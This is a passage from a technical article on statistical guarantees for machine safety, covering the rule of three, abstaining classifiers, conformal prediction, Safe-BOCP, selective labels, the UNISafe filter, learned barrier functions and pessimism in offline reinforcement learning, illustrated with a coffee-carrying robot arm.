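Suppose an engineer picks a speed for the coffee arm, runs the arm 300 times at that speed and never spills any coffee. The true spill rate is probably low, but it may not be zero. If each run has a probability *p* of a spill, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about

3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A spill rate above 3/*n* would produce *n* clean runs in a row less than 5% of the time, so they treat 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the rate. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, and the same formula gives the earlier figure of 3,000 clean runs for a rate below one in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

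*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a case from radiology. An established contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has one. The upper bound for the new agent is 1.8%, twelve times the rate for the old one. Showing that the new agent is at least as safe would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

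The rule depends on several conditions:

- Every run has the same probability of a spill, independently of the others. If all 3,000 runs follow one path, they say little about other paths.
- Somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and for how long.
- The engineer counts every run. If one of the 3,000 runs spills the coffee, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or one in 630, and the engineer can't discard that run and start again.
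- The engineer chose the speed before counting. Suppose 100 different settings each spill the coffee in 5% of runs, and the engineer tests each one 100 times. There is a 45% chance that at least one setting has a clean record, and the rule would then give it a false upper bound of 3%.

An upper bound can also mislead when used in a further calculation. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 newborns before its first positive result, for a baby girl. About one baby in 250,000 has the disorder. If the doctors had used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%. The best estimate of the false-positive rate, which also drew on expert knowledge, gave a chance of about 5%. Using the seemingly cautious bound would therefore have made the illness seem less likely.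 Similarly, engineers who assume a high false-alarm rate for a safety monitor could dismiss a real alarm.

### Answering only some cases

A count of clean runs applies to only one fixed way of operating. Software that judges many cases can also lower its error rate by declining to judge doubtful ones. Computer scientists call such software a *selective* or *abstaining* classifier, and research on it goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

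El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, measure its performance by the share of cases it answers and the error rate among those answers. Suppose some software labels paths as safe or unsafe and attaches a confidence score to each label. With invented counts:

| Minimum confidence | Answered (of 1,000) | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
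|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 70% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 90% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 99% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |

Plotting the last column against the share answered gives the *risk-coverage curve*. In this name, "coverage" means the share of all cases answered, whether safe or unsafe. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the curve the way many engineers would, setting a limit on the error rate and then answering as many cases as possible within it.

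*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) works out the best curve that a given classifier could have. The software in the table labels 900 paths correctly, so with a perfect confidence score it could answer those 900 without error. If it answered 950, it would make 50 errors, an error rate of 5.3%. Real classifiers do worse, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) bounds the shortfall by the sum of three terms: randomness in the labels, inaccurate probability estimates, and a confidence score that ranks cases in the wrong order.

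### Answering with no errors at all

El-Yaniv and Wiener also worked out when a classifier can be certain of making no errors. They assume that the correct rule belongs to a known set of candidates and that every training label is right. The classifier then answers only where all the candidates that fit the training data agree, which is the principle behind Chou and colleagues' "unsure" cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other method with the same certainty can answer more cases.

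They also prove a limit on how much such a classifier declines. With *N* candidate rules and *m* random examples, the unanswered share is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(0.69*N* + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

In the earlier coffee example there were 28 possible cutoffs. With 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the classifier would leave at most 2.2% of cases unanswered. With a million candidate rules, the formula guarantees nothing until there are about 700,000 examples. For an ordinary classifier, which may make occasional errors, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of *N*, which is about 14 for a million rules. A better proof could not remove this gap in general, because the formula is correct to within a constant factor for some sets of rules.

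When there are infinitely many candidates, the share of new cases that the classifier answers can be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener place safe cases on one arc and unsafe cases on another, with the two arcs bulging towards each other, and allow any straight line as the boundary. The classifier can certify a new case as safe only if it lies inside the polygon whose corners are the known safe cases. But the arc bulges out beyond the polygon's straight edges, so every new safe case falls outside it, and some line that fits all the data puts that case on the wrong side. The same holds for unsafe cases. The classifier therefore abstains on every new case, even after a million examples, when an ordinary straight-line classifier would make hardly any errors.

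El-Yaniv and Wiener get a better result when the cases come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters and the boundary is linear. They can then guarantee that the classifier answers at least a minimum share of cases, and this minimum rises with the number of examples.

### When test cases can be anything

These results assume that future cases come from the same source as the training examples. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption and lets an attacker who has studied the classifier choose the test cases. It still assumes that the correct rule doesn't change and belongs to a known class.

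An attacker who finds a single mistake can submit it a thousand times, and a classifier that fixes in advance which cases it will answer has no way to notice. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, therefore examines a whole batch of unlabelled test cases before it answers any of them:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
2. It looks for another rule that fits all the training examples but disagrees with the classifier on many of the test cases.
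3. It declines the cases on which the two disagree, then looks for another such rule among the remaining cases. It stops when no rule disagrees on more than a small share of the batch.

The correct rule is always among the rules Rejectron searches in the second step. If the classifier were still wrong about many cases, the correct rule would classify those cases differently, so the search would continue.

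The guarantee needs a lot of data. For a rule with a single cutoff, 10,000 labelled examples and 10,000 unlabelled test cases are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that Rejectron answers at most 19% of future test cases wrongly and declines at most 9% of ordinary cases. With a million of each, these limits fall to about 2% and 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes of rules, no algorithm could improve much faster than this as data is added.

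Rejectron's guarantees limit refusals only on cases like the training examples, because a good classifier should sometimes decline most of what it receives. If the test cases have nothing in common with the training examples, Rejectron may decline all of them.

In a small experiment, the team trained classifiers on eight lower-case handwritten letters. They then built a test set in which half the images were ordinary letters and half were near-copies of one misclassified image per letter. SelectiveNet, an abstaining neural network, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on the adversarial test. The second figure seems to count only the copied images, since including the ordinary half would have lowered it. A simplified variant of Rejectron kept both errors and refusals low at a suitable threshold. When the unfamiliar images were capital letters instead, SelectiveNet's error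 rate was only 0.81%, though it declined to classify 46% of that test set.

A robot that has to accept or reject each path immediately can't wait for a batch. Its engineers could still run the check every evening to find out which of the day's decisions were doubtful.

### Conformal prediction with 99 calibration runs

*Conformal prediction* does not require a known class of rules or an accurate model. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the theory over several decades, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) is a standard tutorial. The most common version, split conformal prediction, sets some data aside to measure how wrong the model tends to be.

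Suppose a model predicts the clearance of a path, which is the distance in centimetres from the coffee's highest point up to the rim. A negative clearance means a spill. The engineers want a lower bound that the true clearance falls below at most 10% of the time.

1. They fit the model to one set of runs.
2. They run the arm on 99 further paths. For each path, the score is the predicted clearance minus the actual clearance, so a high score means that the model was too optimistic.
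3. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 0.6 centimetres.
4. For a new path, they subtract the threshold from the prediction. A predicted clearance of 1.0 gives a lower bound of 0.4.
5. The software accepts the path if the lower bound is at least 0.

If the new path comes from the same source as the 99 calibration paths, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it doesn't exceed the 90th calibration score and the bound is correct. In general, with *n* scores and an error level α, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For an error level of 1%, the threshold is the largest of the 99 scores, and an error level of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration runs.

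A poor model produces high scores, which raise the threshold and shrink the estimated safe region, but the guarantee still holds. The guarantee covers different errors depending on which cases the engineers calibrate on. If they have only safe demonstrations, they can score each one by how unfamiliar it looks and follow the same steps. The threshold then limits false refusals to 10%, but not false acceptances.

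### A promise about the average

The 10% failure rate is an average over all paths. If 90% of paths are slow and 10% are fast, the bound could fail for 5% of the slow ones and 55% of the fast ones and still meet the guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates cite proofs that no method can give the same guarantee for every individual case under arbitrary continuous distributions, at least with bounds narrow enough to be useful.

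The guarantee also averages over all the calibration runs that the engineers could have collected. With 99 runs, the true error rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the rate for any one set may be 7% or 13%.

The 10% is also a share of all proposed paths, not of the accepted paths alone. Suppose the software receives 1,000 proposals and accepts 200. The bound may fail for 100 proposals, and if all 100 are among those accepted, up to half of the accepted paths could spill. A planner that searches for the fastest acceptable path makes this more likely, because it tends to select paths for which the model's predictions are too optimistic.

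Statisticians have tried to restore the guarantee for selected cases by calibrating only on suitable past cases. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the choice of those cases affects both whether the bounds are valid and how informative they are. According to *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026), earlier methods can give bounds too wide to be useful, and they work only when selection depends only on the current case and past selection decisions. A planner that learns from the outcomes of its accepted paths does not meet that condition.

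### Holding a violation rate without SafeOpt's assumptions

SafeOpt's guarantee requires an upper limit on the RKHS norm, which engineers rarely know. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, replace that limit with feedback from the tests. Their algorithm, Safe-BOCP, lets engineers choose what share of tests may be unsafe, then adjusts the multiplier of the standard deviation after every test to stay within that share.

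Safe-BOCP keeps a running total that rises after an unsafe test and falls after a safe one. The multiplier is 0 when the total is 0 or less, about 2 when the total is 0.95, and infinite when the total reaches 1. An infinite multiplier shrinks the certified region to the seed set, which is known to be safe, so the next test cannot be unsafe.

Suppose the engineers plan 50 tests, allow 15 to be unsafe, and start with a total of 0. With the step size that Zhang and colleagues used in simulation, an unsafe test adds about 1.45 to the total and a safe one subtracts about 0.55. After one spill the total is 1.45, so the arm must use a seed setting for its next test, which lowers the total to 0.90. Safe-BOCP then explores again with a multiplier of about 1.6. Repeated spills force the algorithm back to the seed set before it exceeds its allowance, however badly the Gaussian process fits the arm.

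Zhang and colleagues compared it with SafeOpt, which aims for no unsafe tests. Percentages of the best value are relative to the best setting that satisfies the constraint.

| Experiment | SafeOpt | Safe-BOCP |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated function, correct model, 20 tests, 10% may be unsafe | No unsafe tests; about 83% of the best value | Within 10%; 84.5% of the best value |
| Simulated function, wrong kernel, 50 tests, 30% may be unsafe | Above 30% for much of the run; 94.5% of the best value by test 25 | Within 30% throughout; 97.5% of the best value by test 20 |
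| Film recommendations, 10 users, 100 films each | Recommended some films that users rated below the threshold | Kept to each chosen rate |
| Simulated chemical reactor, noisy measurements, 50 tests | Met the safety target only when the noise was large | Met the target at every noise level |

SafeOpt did better with more noise in the reactor because noise widens its intervals. Safe-BOCP's lead of 1.5 percentage points in the first row slightly overstates its advantage, because it was allowed up to 2 unsafe tests out of 20.

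When measurements are noisy, an unsafe test may look safe, so Safe-BOCP counts a test as unsafe unless its measured score is above a set cushion. For 25 tests and 90% confidence in the whole run, the cushion must be large enough that the noise exceeds it in only about 0.4% of measurements. For bell-shaped noise, that cushion is about 2.6 standard deviations. To set it, the engineers need to know the noise distribution or have samples of it.

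The engineers give up the goal of having no accidents. An allowance of 10% over 50 tests permits five spills, possibly all early in the run, and a small splash counts the same as a full cup on the floor. Zhang and colleagues state the guarantee for any rate above zero, but the first exploratory test may already be unsafe, so the guarantee can hold only if the allowance covers at least one unsafe test, which means a rate of at least 2% for 50 tests. Allowing an unsafe test is reasonable for film recommendations and for coffee, but a team tuning an aircraft could not accept it.

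### When future cases differ from the calibration cases

Split conformal prediction relies on new cases coming from the same source as the calibration cases. Suppose people begin to fill their cups 0.3 centimetres higher, and the software can't measure the change. Every actual clearance falls by 0.3 centimetres, so every score rises by 0.3. The bound, which used to fail only for paths that scored above 0.6, now fails for any path that would have scored above 0.3 before the change. If 30% of paths had such scores, the error rate rises from 10% to 30%, while the software still reports 10%.

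Angelopoulos and Bates mention versions of conformal prediction that handle a changed mix of cases by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. These work if the engineers know how the mix has changed and the old data include enough similar cases. They would not help with the fuller cups, because a fuller cup gives a different result at the same recorded tilt and speed.

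Online methods such as Safe-BOCP avoid the problem by adjusting after each outcome, but they must observe the outcomes and can react only after errors have happened. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) applies this approach to systems that may answer "I don't know". Its method learns from partial feedback and doesn't assume a fixed source of cases. An attacker can still do harm before the system adapts, because repeating one accepted unsafe case gives an error rate of 100% until the threshold moves.

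### When refusals hide their own errors

If a system never runs the paths it rejects, its data can't show which of them were safe. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them. Their records therefore eventually reveal false acceptances but not false refusals.

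*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how severe this problem can become when a lender keeps retraining its model. In the paper's example, 90% of applicants belong to one group, 10% belong to another, and everyone would repay. The model is deliberately crude. Its estimated repayment rates for the two groups always add up to 100%, and it can never give the larger group the higher estimate. If the lender trained the model on everyone, the estimates would settle at 50% for each group and the lender would accept everyone. But if the model starts with even a slightly higher estimate for the smaller group, the lender accepts only that group and sees all of its members repay. Retraining on those records pushes the estimate for the smaller group towards 100% and the estimate for the larger group towards 0%, although nobody in the larger group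 has ever defaulted.

The resulting model is as far from the correct one as its permitted range allows, and collecting more records of the same kind would not help. The example is artificial, but a similar error could occur with the coffee arm. If its engineers recalibrate only on accepted paths, they may see more and more successes and no evidence that the region is too small.

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy still uses the recorded features of rejected applicants. For each of them, the lender states a lowest and a highest plausible probability of repayment, and the model trains against a worst-case loss based on that range. After one round of retraining, the distance from the model that complete records would give is at most proportional to

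(share of applicants rejected) × (average width of their ranges).

If the lender rejects 40% of applicants and can state each probability to within a range of 0.2, multiplying the rejected share by the width of the range gives 0.08. If it knows nothing about the rejected applicants, every range runs from 0 to 1 and the product is 0.4. To narrow the ranges, the lender needs either outside knowledge or an assumption about how repayment changes when it changes its model. With that assumption, it can use earlier accepted cases to narrow them. In lending simulations, the method closely matched retraining with complete records. The theory guarantees that the model stays within a limited distance of the right answer, but not that retraining ever converges.

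The problem is harder when a person made the original decisions. A judge may release a defendant because of something said in court but not recorded, so released and detained defendants with identical files may differ. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that for some measures of error the data then determine only a range of possible values. Getting a single value requires assuming that the recorded facts account for any relevant difference between the released and the detained, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. Software with a fixed threshold violates the second assumption because it never accepts anything on the wrong side of it.

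Engineers can estimate how many rejections are false by accepting a small random share of the cases they would otherwise reject. The coffee arm, for example, could run one in fifty of its rejected paths over a sink. A lender could do the same with rejected applicants and accept some extra defaults. If a single false acceptance could kill someone, engineers would need a simulator or an expert's judgement instead, and either could be wrong about the cases the system has never tried.

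## Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

When nobody can test a case or judge it reliably, a system can check how closely the case resembles its data. A common rule is to avoid anything *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the data used to make the estimate. The rule needs no examples of failure, which makes it attractive where they are scarce. It works well only if unfamiliar cases are dangerous often enough to be worth rejecting, familiar cases are safe, and the system can tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones.

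### When familiarity and safety come apart

Suppose 200 of 1,000 proposed paths for the coffee arm are unlike any demonstration. If 100 of the 200 would spill the coffee, rejecting them all prevents 100 spills but also refuses 100 safe paths. If only 2 would, the rule refuses 198 safe paths to prevent 2 spills. The engineers cannot tell from safe demonstrations which case applies.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) includes a case where unfamiliar states were safe. A simulated car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of a small square. It could safely drive out of the square, but the training data did not cover the area outside, so a penalty on unfamiliar states would have penalized leaving. The researchers used the car's true position to switch the penalty off outside the square. A robot that has only camera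 images usually can't make this correction, because somebody must already know that the unfamiliar area is safe.

Familiar states can also be dangerous. For an experiment with the block-stacking game Jenga, the same team recorded 720 attempts, 90 of which failed. A collapsing tower was therefore familiar to the robot, and a filter that checked only for novelty would have accepted it. Removing the failed attempts does not fully solve this problem. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) requires demonstrations that contain no state from which failure is unavoidable, such as a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

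### A model that imagines an escape

The third premise fails when a system's own predictions make an unfamiliar situation look familiar. Seo and colleagues designed a safety filter, UNISafe, for this problem. It uses a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict the results of actions. The world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A classifier then estimates whether a latent state represents a failure. Together, these let the filter simulate actions and check for predicted failures before the robot acts.

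In one example, a car must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but no car in the training data enters the rectangle. When the world model predicts the result of driving in, the imagined car jumps out to a safe position. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the real car drive into the rectangle.

UNISafe checks whether the world model has had enough training on this action in this state. Checking only whether the predicted state looks familiar does not help, because the state after the jump looks ordinary. Seo and colleagues compared several checks on a simulated car whose training data contained only safe drives. With a check on the predicted state alone, the filter accepted 44% of unsafe states. Checking how common each combination of state and action was in the data reduced this to 12%, and UNISafe's own check reduced it to 5%.

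### Measuring disagreement

UNISafe's check uses an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. The ensemble had ten networks for the car and five for the robot arm. Each network predicts the next latent state as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. Their predictions agree in well-covered situations and tend to differ in others.

The uncertainty score is the entropy of all the curves mixed together minus the average entropy of the individual curves, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation *s* and means a distance *d* apart, the score works out as

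−ln[½(1 + e^(−*d*²/4*s*²))].

Suppose two networks predict coffee heights 1 centimetre apart. If each has a standard deviation of 0.2 centimetres, the score is 0.69, close to its maximum for two networks. If each has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the score is only 0.03, because the networks predict wide, largely overlapping ranges of heights. The score is therefore meant to respond to a lack of data rather than to inherent randomness.

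The networks can still agree on a wrong prediction. They are also separate from the world model, because training several copies of the world model proved unstable and gave less reliable scores. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble may not capture the world model's true uncertainty, and that the model can be wrong even in familiar situations.

### The combined failure set and the fallback

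UNISafe treats a state as a failure if the classifier recognises it as one or if the uncertainty score *u* of the step that led there exceeds a threshold ε. It combines the two conditions into one margin,

*m* = min{ℓ, κ(ε − *u*)},

where ℓ is the classifier's margin, positive for safe states, and κ is a positive constant. The filter also has to check that the robot can avoid failure later, so it learns a value for each state,

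*V*(now) = min{*m*(now), the highest *V*(next) that any action can reach}.

This value is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts to keep that margin as large as possible. UNISafe uses reinforcement learning inside the world model to approximate the value and to learn a *fallback policy* that picks the action with the highest value.

For example, let ε = 0.5 and κ = 1, and consider only one step ahead. One action leads to a state with a classifier margin of 0.9 but an uncertainty of 0.8, so its combined margin is −0.3. Another leads to a state with a margin of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1, so its combined margin is 0.2. A filter that used only the classifier would rank the first action higher, but UNISafe ranks the second higher.

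During operation, a person or another program proposes each action. UNISafe replaces the action with the fallback if the action's uncertainty exceeds ε or if the value of the state it leads to is too low. If the fallback is also too uncertain, the robot halts. In the Jenga task, changing the colour of the target block left the uncertainty below the threshold, so the filter kept working, but larger changes to the scene made the robot halt.

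### What the threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction, using recorded runs kept out of training. In the block experiment, they used 100 runs and found, for each one, the uncertainty value that 95% of its steps stayed below. They took the 96th smallest of these values as the threshold. With at least 95% probability, a new run from the same source will have at least 95% of its steps below the threshold.

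This guarantee limits how often the uncertainty check rejects familiar steps, but not how often the filter accepts unsafe ones. To limit that as well, the team would need a labeled sample of unfamiliar failures, representative of those the robot will meet. No such sample exists, because nobody has recorded these failures, and once someone records a failure and trains on it, it becomes familiar.

The car with only safe training data shows how little the guarantee says about false acceptance:

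| Threshold | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 93% | 5% |
| Lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 3% |
| Raised by 0.3 | 99% | 56% |

Raising the threshold never makes the check reject more familiar steps, so the guarantee still holds in the last row, even though the filter there accepts more than half of the unsafe states. The team could measure these rates only because they knew the car's exact dynamics and could compute the true safe region. The test also suited the rule, because the recorded cars had never entered the dangerous area.

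### What UNISafe's experiments found

Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, an earlier filter that uses a world model but considers only known failures. Their first test used the car with the central obstacle, with training data from 1,000 expert drives that avoided danger and 50 random drives, some of which did not. LatentSafe classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe 5%. When the car started from 181 difficult positions, where it was safe but pointed at the obstacle, LatentSafe's fallback kept it safe 63% of the time and UNISafe's 82%. Across all of the roughly 10,000 safe starting positions, the rates were 98% and 97%, so UNISafe's fallback did better only from the difficult ones.

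The benefit was also larger when the data contained fewer failures. The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of safe states accepted and the share of unsafe states rejected. With no random drives, it was 50% for LatentSafe, no better than guessing, and 84% for UNISafe. With 500 or more random drives, both reached 97%. Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe therefore helped make up for missing examples of failure, but added nothing measurable once the data contained enough of them.

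In the second experiment, a simulated Franka robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the stack. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
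| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with a score that includes inherent randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter in the third row relies entirely on this rule, because it was trained only on successes and can recognise failures only as unfamiliar. Compared with that filter, UNISafe reduced failures by 8 percentage points, but the share of unfinished attempts rose by 7 points and the success rate hardly changed. The method in the last row had the fewest failures but completed fewer tasks than the robot with no filter.

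UNISafe overrode 38% of actions. This is consistent with the 5% in its guarantee, which covers only the uncertainty check on runs like the recorded ones. The filter also overrides actions that lead to known failures, and each intervention can move the arm into situations that the recordings do not cover.

UNISafe had a larger advantage when the team changed the size, weight and friction of the blocks. Failures fell from 52% without a filter to 22% with UNISafe, and successes rose from 48% to 64%. The filter trained only on successes overrode 51% of actions here, but 46% of attempts failed.

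In the Jenga experiment, the team used a real Franka arm to replay 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. With LatentSafe, 82% of the replays still ended in failure, even though the team had set LatentSafe's threshold more cautiously to make the comparison fair, while with UNISafe 8% did. LatentSafe overrode 8% of actions and UNISafe 19%. This is strong evidence that UNISafe catches dangerous actions on real hardware, but it says little about false refusals because every sequence needed stopping. A person also played the game with UNISafe's help and could make careful moves freely, but the team did not report how many safe moves the filter blocked. The blocks always started in the same arrangement. The filter could detect that an entirely different arrangement was unfamiliar, but could not protect the tower.

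### Barrier functions learned from recorded behaviour

Other researchers build the same rule into control barrier functions. A barrier function *B* is positive inside the estimated safe region and negative outside it. At each moment, the filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that keeps *B* from falling faster than a set limit, which tightens near the edge. If *B* is the distance to the edge in metres and may fall by at most *B* per second, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot half a metre away at up to half a metre per second.

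To learn such a function, a network needs examples of states where *B* should be negative. Castañeda and colleagues had only safe demonstrations, so they generated the missing examples. They trained a model to imitate the demonstrator, sampled random actions at each recorded state, and kept those to which the model assigned low probability. They then used a learned model of the robot's motion to predict the state each of these actions would lead to, and labelled that state unsafe. In two simulated tasks with camera images, the resulting filter kept the system closer to the demonstrations and made it safer.

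An action that the demonstrator seldom took may be harmless, and may even lead to a state that another demonstration visited. That state is then labeled both safe and unsafe. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, blame these conflicting labels for the method's poor results in a simple navigation task with closely spaced demonstrations. With one controller, the robot collided in every run and never reached its goal.

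Tabbara and Sibai start from recordings of both safe and unsafe behaviour. While training *B* on the labelled states, they add a penalty that lowers its value in states that random actions would lead to. They designed the penalty to have little effect on the recorded states. The filter then tends to steer the system away from states where its own estimates are unreliable.

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use more information about the demonstrator. They assume engineers know which controller the demonstrator would have followed if safety did not matter. States that this controller would visit but the demonstrator avoided are probably unsafe, which is similar to the reasoning in Chou and colleagues' work on avoided paths. Yang and Sibai compared their method with that of Castañeda and colleagues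 and with ROCBF, which labels the states on the outer edge of the demonstrations as unsafe.

In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) learn a barrier function while the robot practises in simulation. During training, they treat the expert's states as safe and the learner's as unsafe, though many of the learner's states may be harmless. They add this barrier to three existing imitation methods, including GAIL, which trains a policy directly, and MPAIL, which plans ahead.

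The table gives a selection of results from the three papers. In the first task, a robot that collided could still reach its goal.

| Task | Filter or method | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation from images, simulated (Tabbara and Sibai) | No filter | 36% | 98% |
| | Barrier without the penalty | 6% | 68% |
| | Barrier with the penalty | 0% | 86% |
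| Navigation round an obstacle, simulated (Yang and Sibai) | ROCBF | 0% | 10% |
| | Barrier from avoided states | 0% | 81% |
| | Barrier from true safety labels | 0% | 86% |
| Obstacle avoidance, physical robot (Vishwakarma and colleagues) | MPAIL alone | 30% | 0% |
| | MPAIL with the barrier | 0% | 65% |
| | GAIL with the barrier | 0% | 5% |

Six of the learned barriers in the table had no collisions, but the share of runs that reached the goal ranged from 5% to 86%. Collision rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a learned barrier. The 0% figures for the physical robot come from only 20 runs each, so by the rule of three, the true collision rates could still be as high as 15%.

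Sacrificing performance does not always improve safety. In a task with a simulated car, ROCBF reached the goal in 6% of runs and collided in 69%. By contrast, adding Tabbara and Sibai's penalty to the barrier reduced the average cost of safety violations from 2.34 to 0.59 and raised the average reward from 0.26 to 0.30 across five controllers for a simulated swimming robot. With no filter, the cost was 1.49 and the reward was 0.32.

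Even the better methods treated some safe areas as unsafe. In Yang and Sibai's navigation task, the demonstrations clustered around the obstacle, so the learned constraint also marked the open space further away as unsafe. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that their method may become too conservative when the expert has shown only a few of the valid ways to do a task. In simulation, adding their barrier to MPAIL reduced collisions from 12% of runs to zero, but it also lowered the average reward from 0.46 to 0.34.

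### Learning from the best recorded outcomes

*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering out unlikely actions and penalising uncertainty, the two ways of keeping a system near its data, both underestimate the true safe region. The paper's method also avoids judging unrecorded actions, but gives more weight to the recorded actions that turned out best.

Suppose the same state appears many times in the recordings, and the next action led to a barrier value of 1 in half the cases and 0 in the other half. Ordinary training would give the state the average, 0.5, although a robot that chose the better action could get 1. V-OCBF penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If an underestimate counts nine times as much, the learned value is 0.9. The drawback is that a good outcome may have been due to luck instead of the action. Tayal and colleagues chose this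 weighting over taking the best outcome because it is less sensitive to luck.

They tested several methods on a simulated vehicle avoiding an obstacle:

| Method | Runs without a violation | Reward | Safe-set volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely actions labelled unsafe (Castañeda and colleagues) | 92.9% | 48.2 | 83.3% |
| Penalty on unfamiliar states (Tabbara and Sibai) | 93.6% | 49.7 | 90.9% |
| V-OCBF | 98.3% | 54.9 | 92.6% |

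V-OCBF was better on all three measures, so its larger region did not make it less safe. The result supports the criticism of the first method more than that of the second, because the second method's region was nearly as large as V-OCBF's. Tayal and colleagues note that V-OCBF has no formal guarantee in practice, because of errors in the learned barrier and the model of motion.

### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

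Tabbara and Sibai adapted their penalty from *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings without further trials. The learner estimates how much reward each action will lead to and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Estimates for unfamiliar actions are unreliable, and the highest estimate is often far too high. The learner cannot correct this error without new trials.

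The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimates for actions that the data cover poorly. Some methods subtract an uncertainty score from the reward. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method, changes the training objective to lower the estimates for actions in general and raise those for recorded actions.

Suppose the coffee arm has 100 possible settings, each with a true average reward between 0 and 1, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. Engineers have tested one setting 100 times and found an average of 0.7. They have tested the other 99 only once each, and the true average of each is 0.5. The highest of those 99 results will be around 3.0. A learner that picks the highest measured average will choose that setting and receive 0.5 on average. A pessimistic learner might subtract 3.7/√*n* from each measured average, where *n* is the number of tests.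 This gives 0.33 for the well-tested setting and about −0.7 for the one that measured 3.0, so the pessimistic learner picks the well-tested setting, which is better.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) argues that pessimism is optimal as well as helpful. For a class of problems with linear structure, it proves that a pessimistic algorithm comes within a factor of the best performance any algorithm could guarantee from the same data. The factor depends on the size and length of the problem.

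### Whether pessimism is the best rule

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, questioned what such results establish. They studied the simple problem in the example, where a learner picks one of *k* settings from a fixed set of tests. They considered all rules that choose the setting with the highest

average + α/√*n*.

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic about settings with few tests, a positive α makes it optimistic about them, and zero makes it neutral. The quantity measured was *regret*, the expected difference between the true averages of the best setting and the chosen one.

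In the worst case, the three kinds of rule are almost equally good. No rule can guarantee a regret much below 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tests of the least-tested setting. Xiao and colleagues prove that every rule with a moderate α, whether positive or negative, has a regret of at most

12√(ln(*k*/δ)/*n*),

where δ is a small number that depends on *k* and *n*. This matches the limit apart from a logarithmic factor. The reason is that a barely tested setting may be either excellent or poor. A pessimistic rule loses if it is excellent, an optimistic rule loses if it is poor, and the data cannot show which is true.

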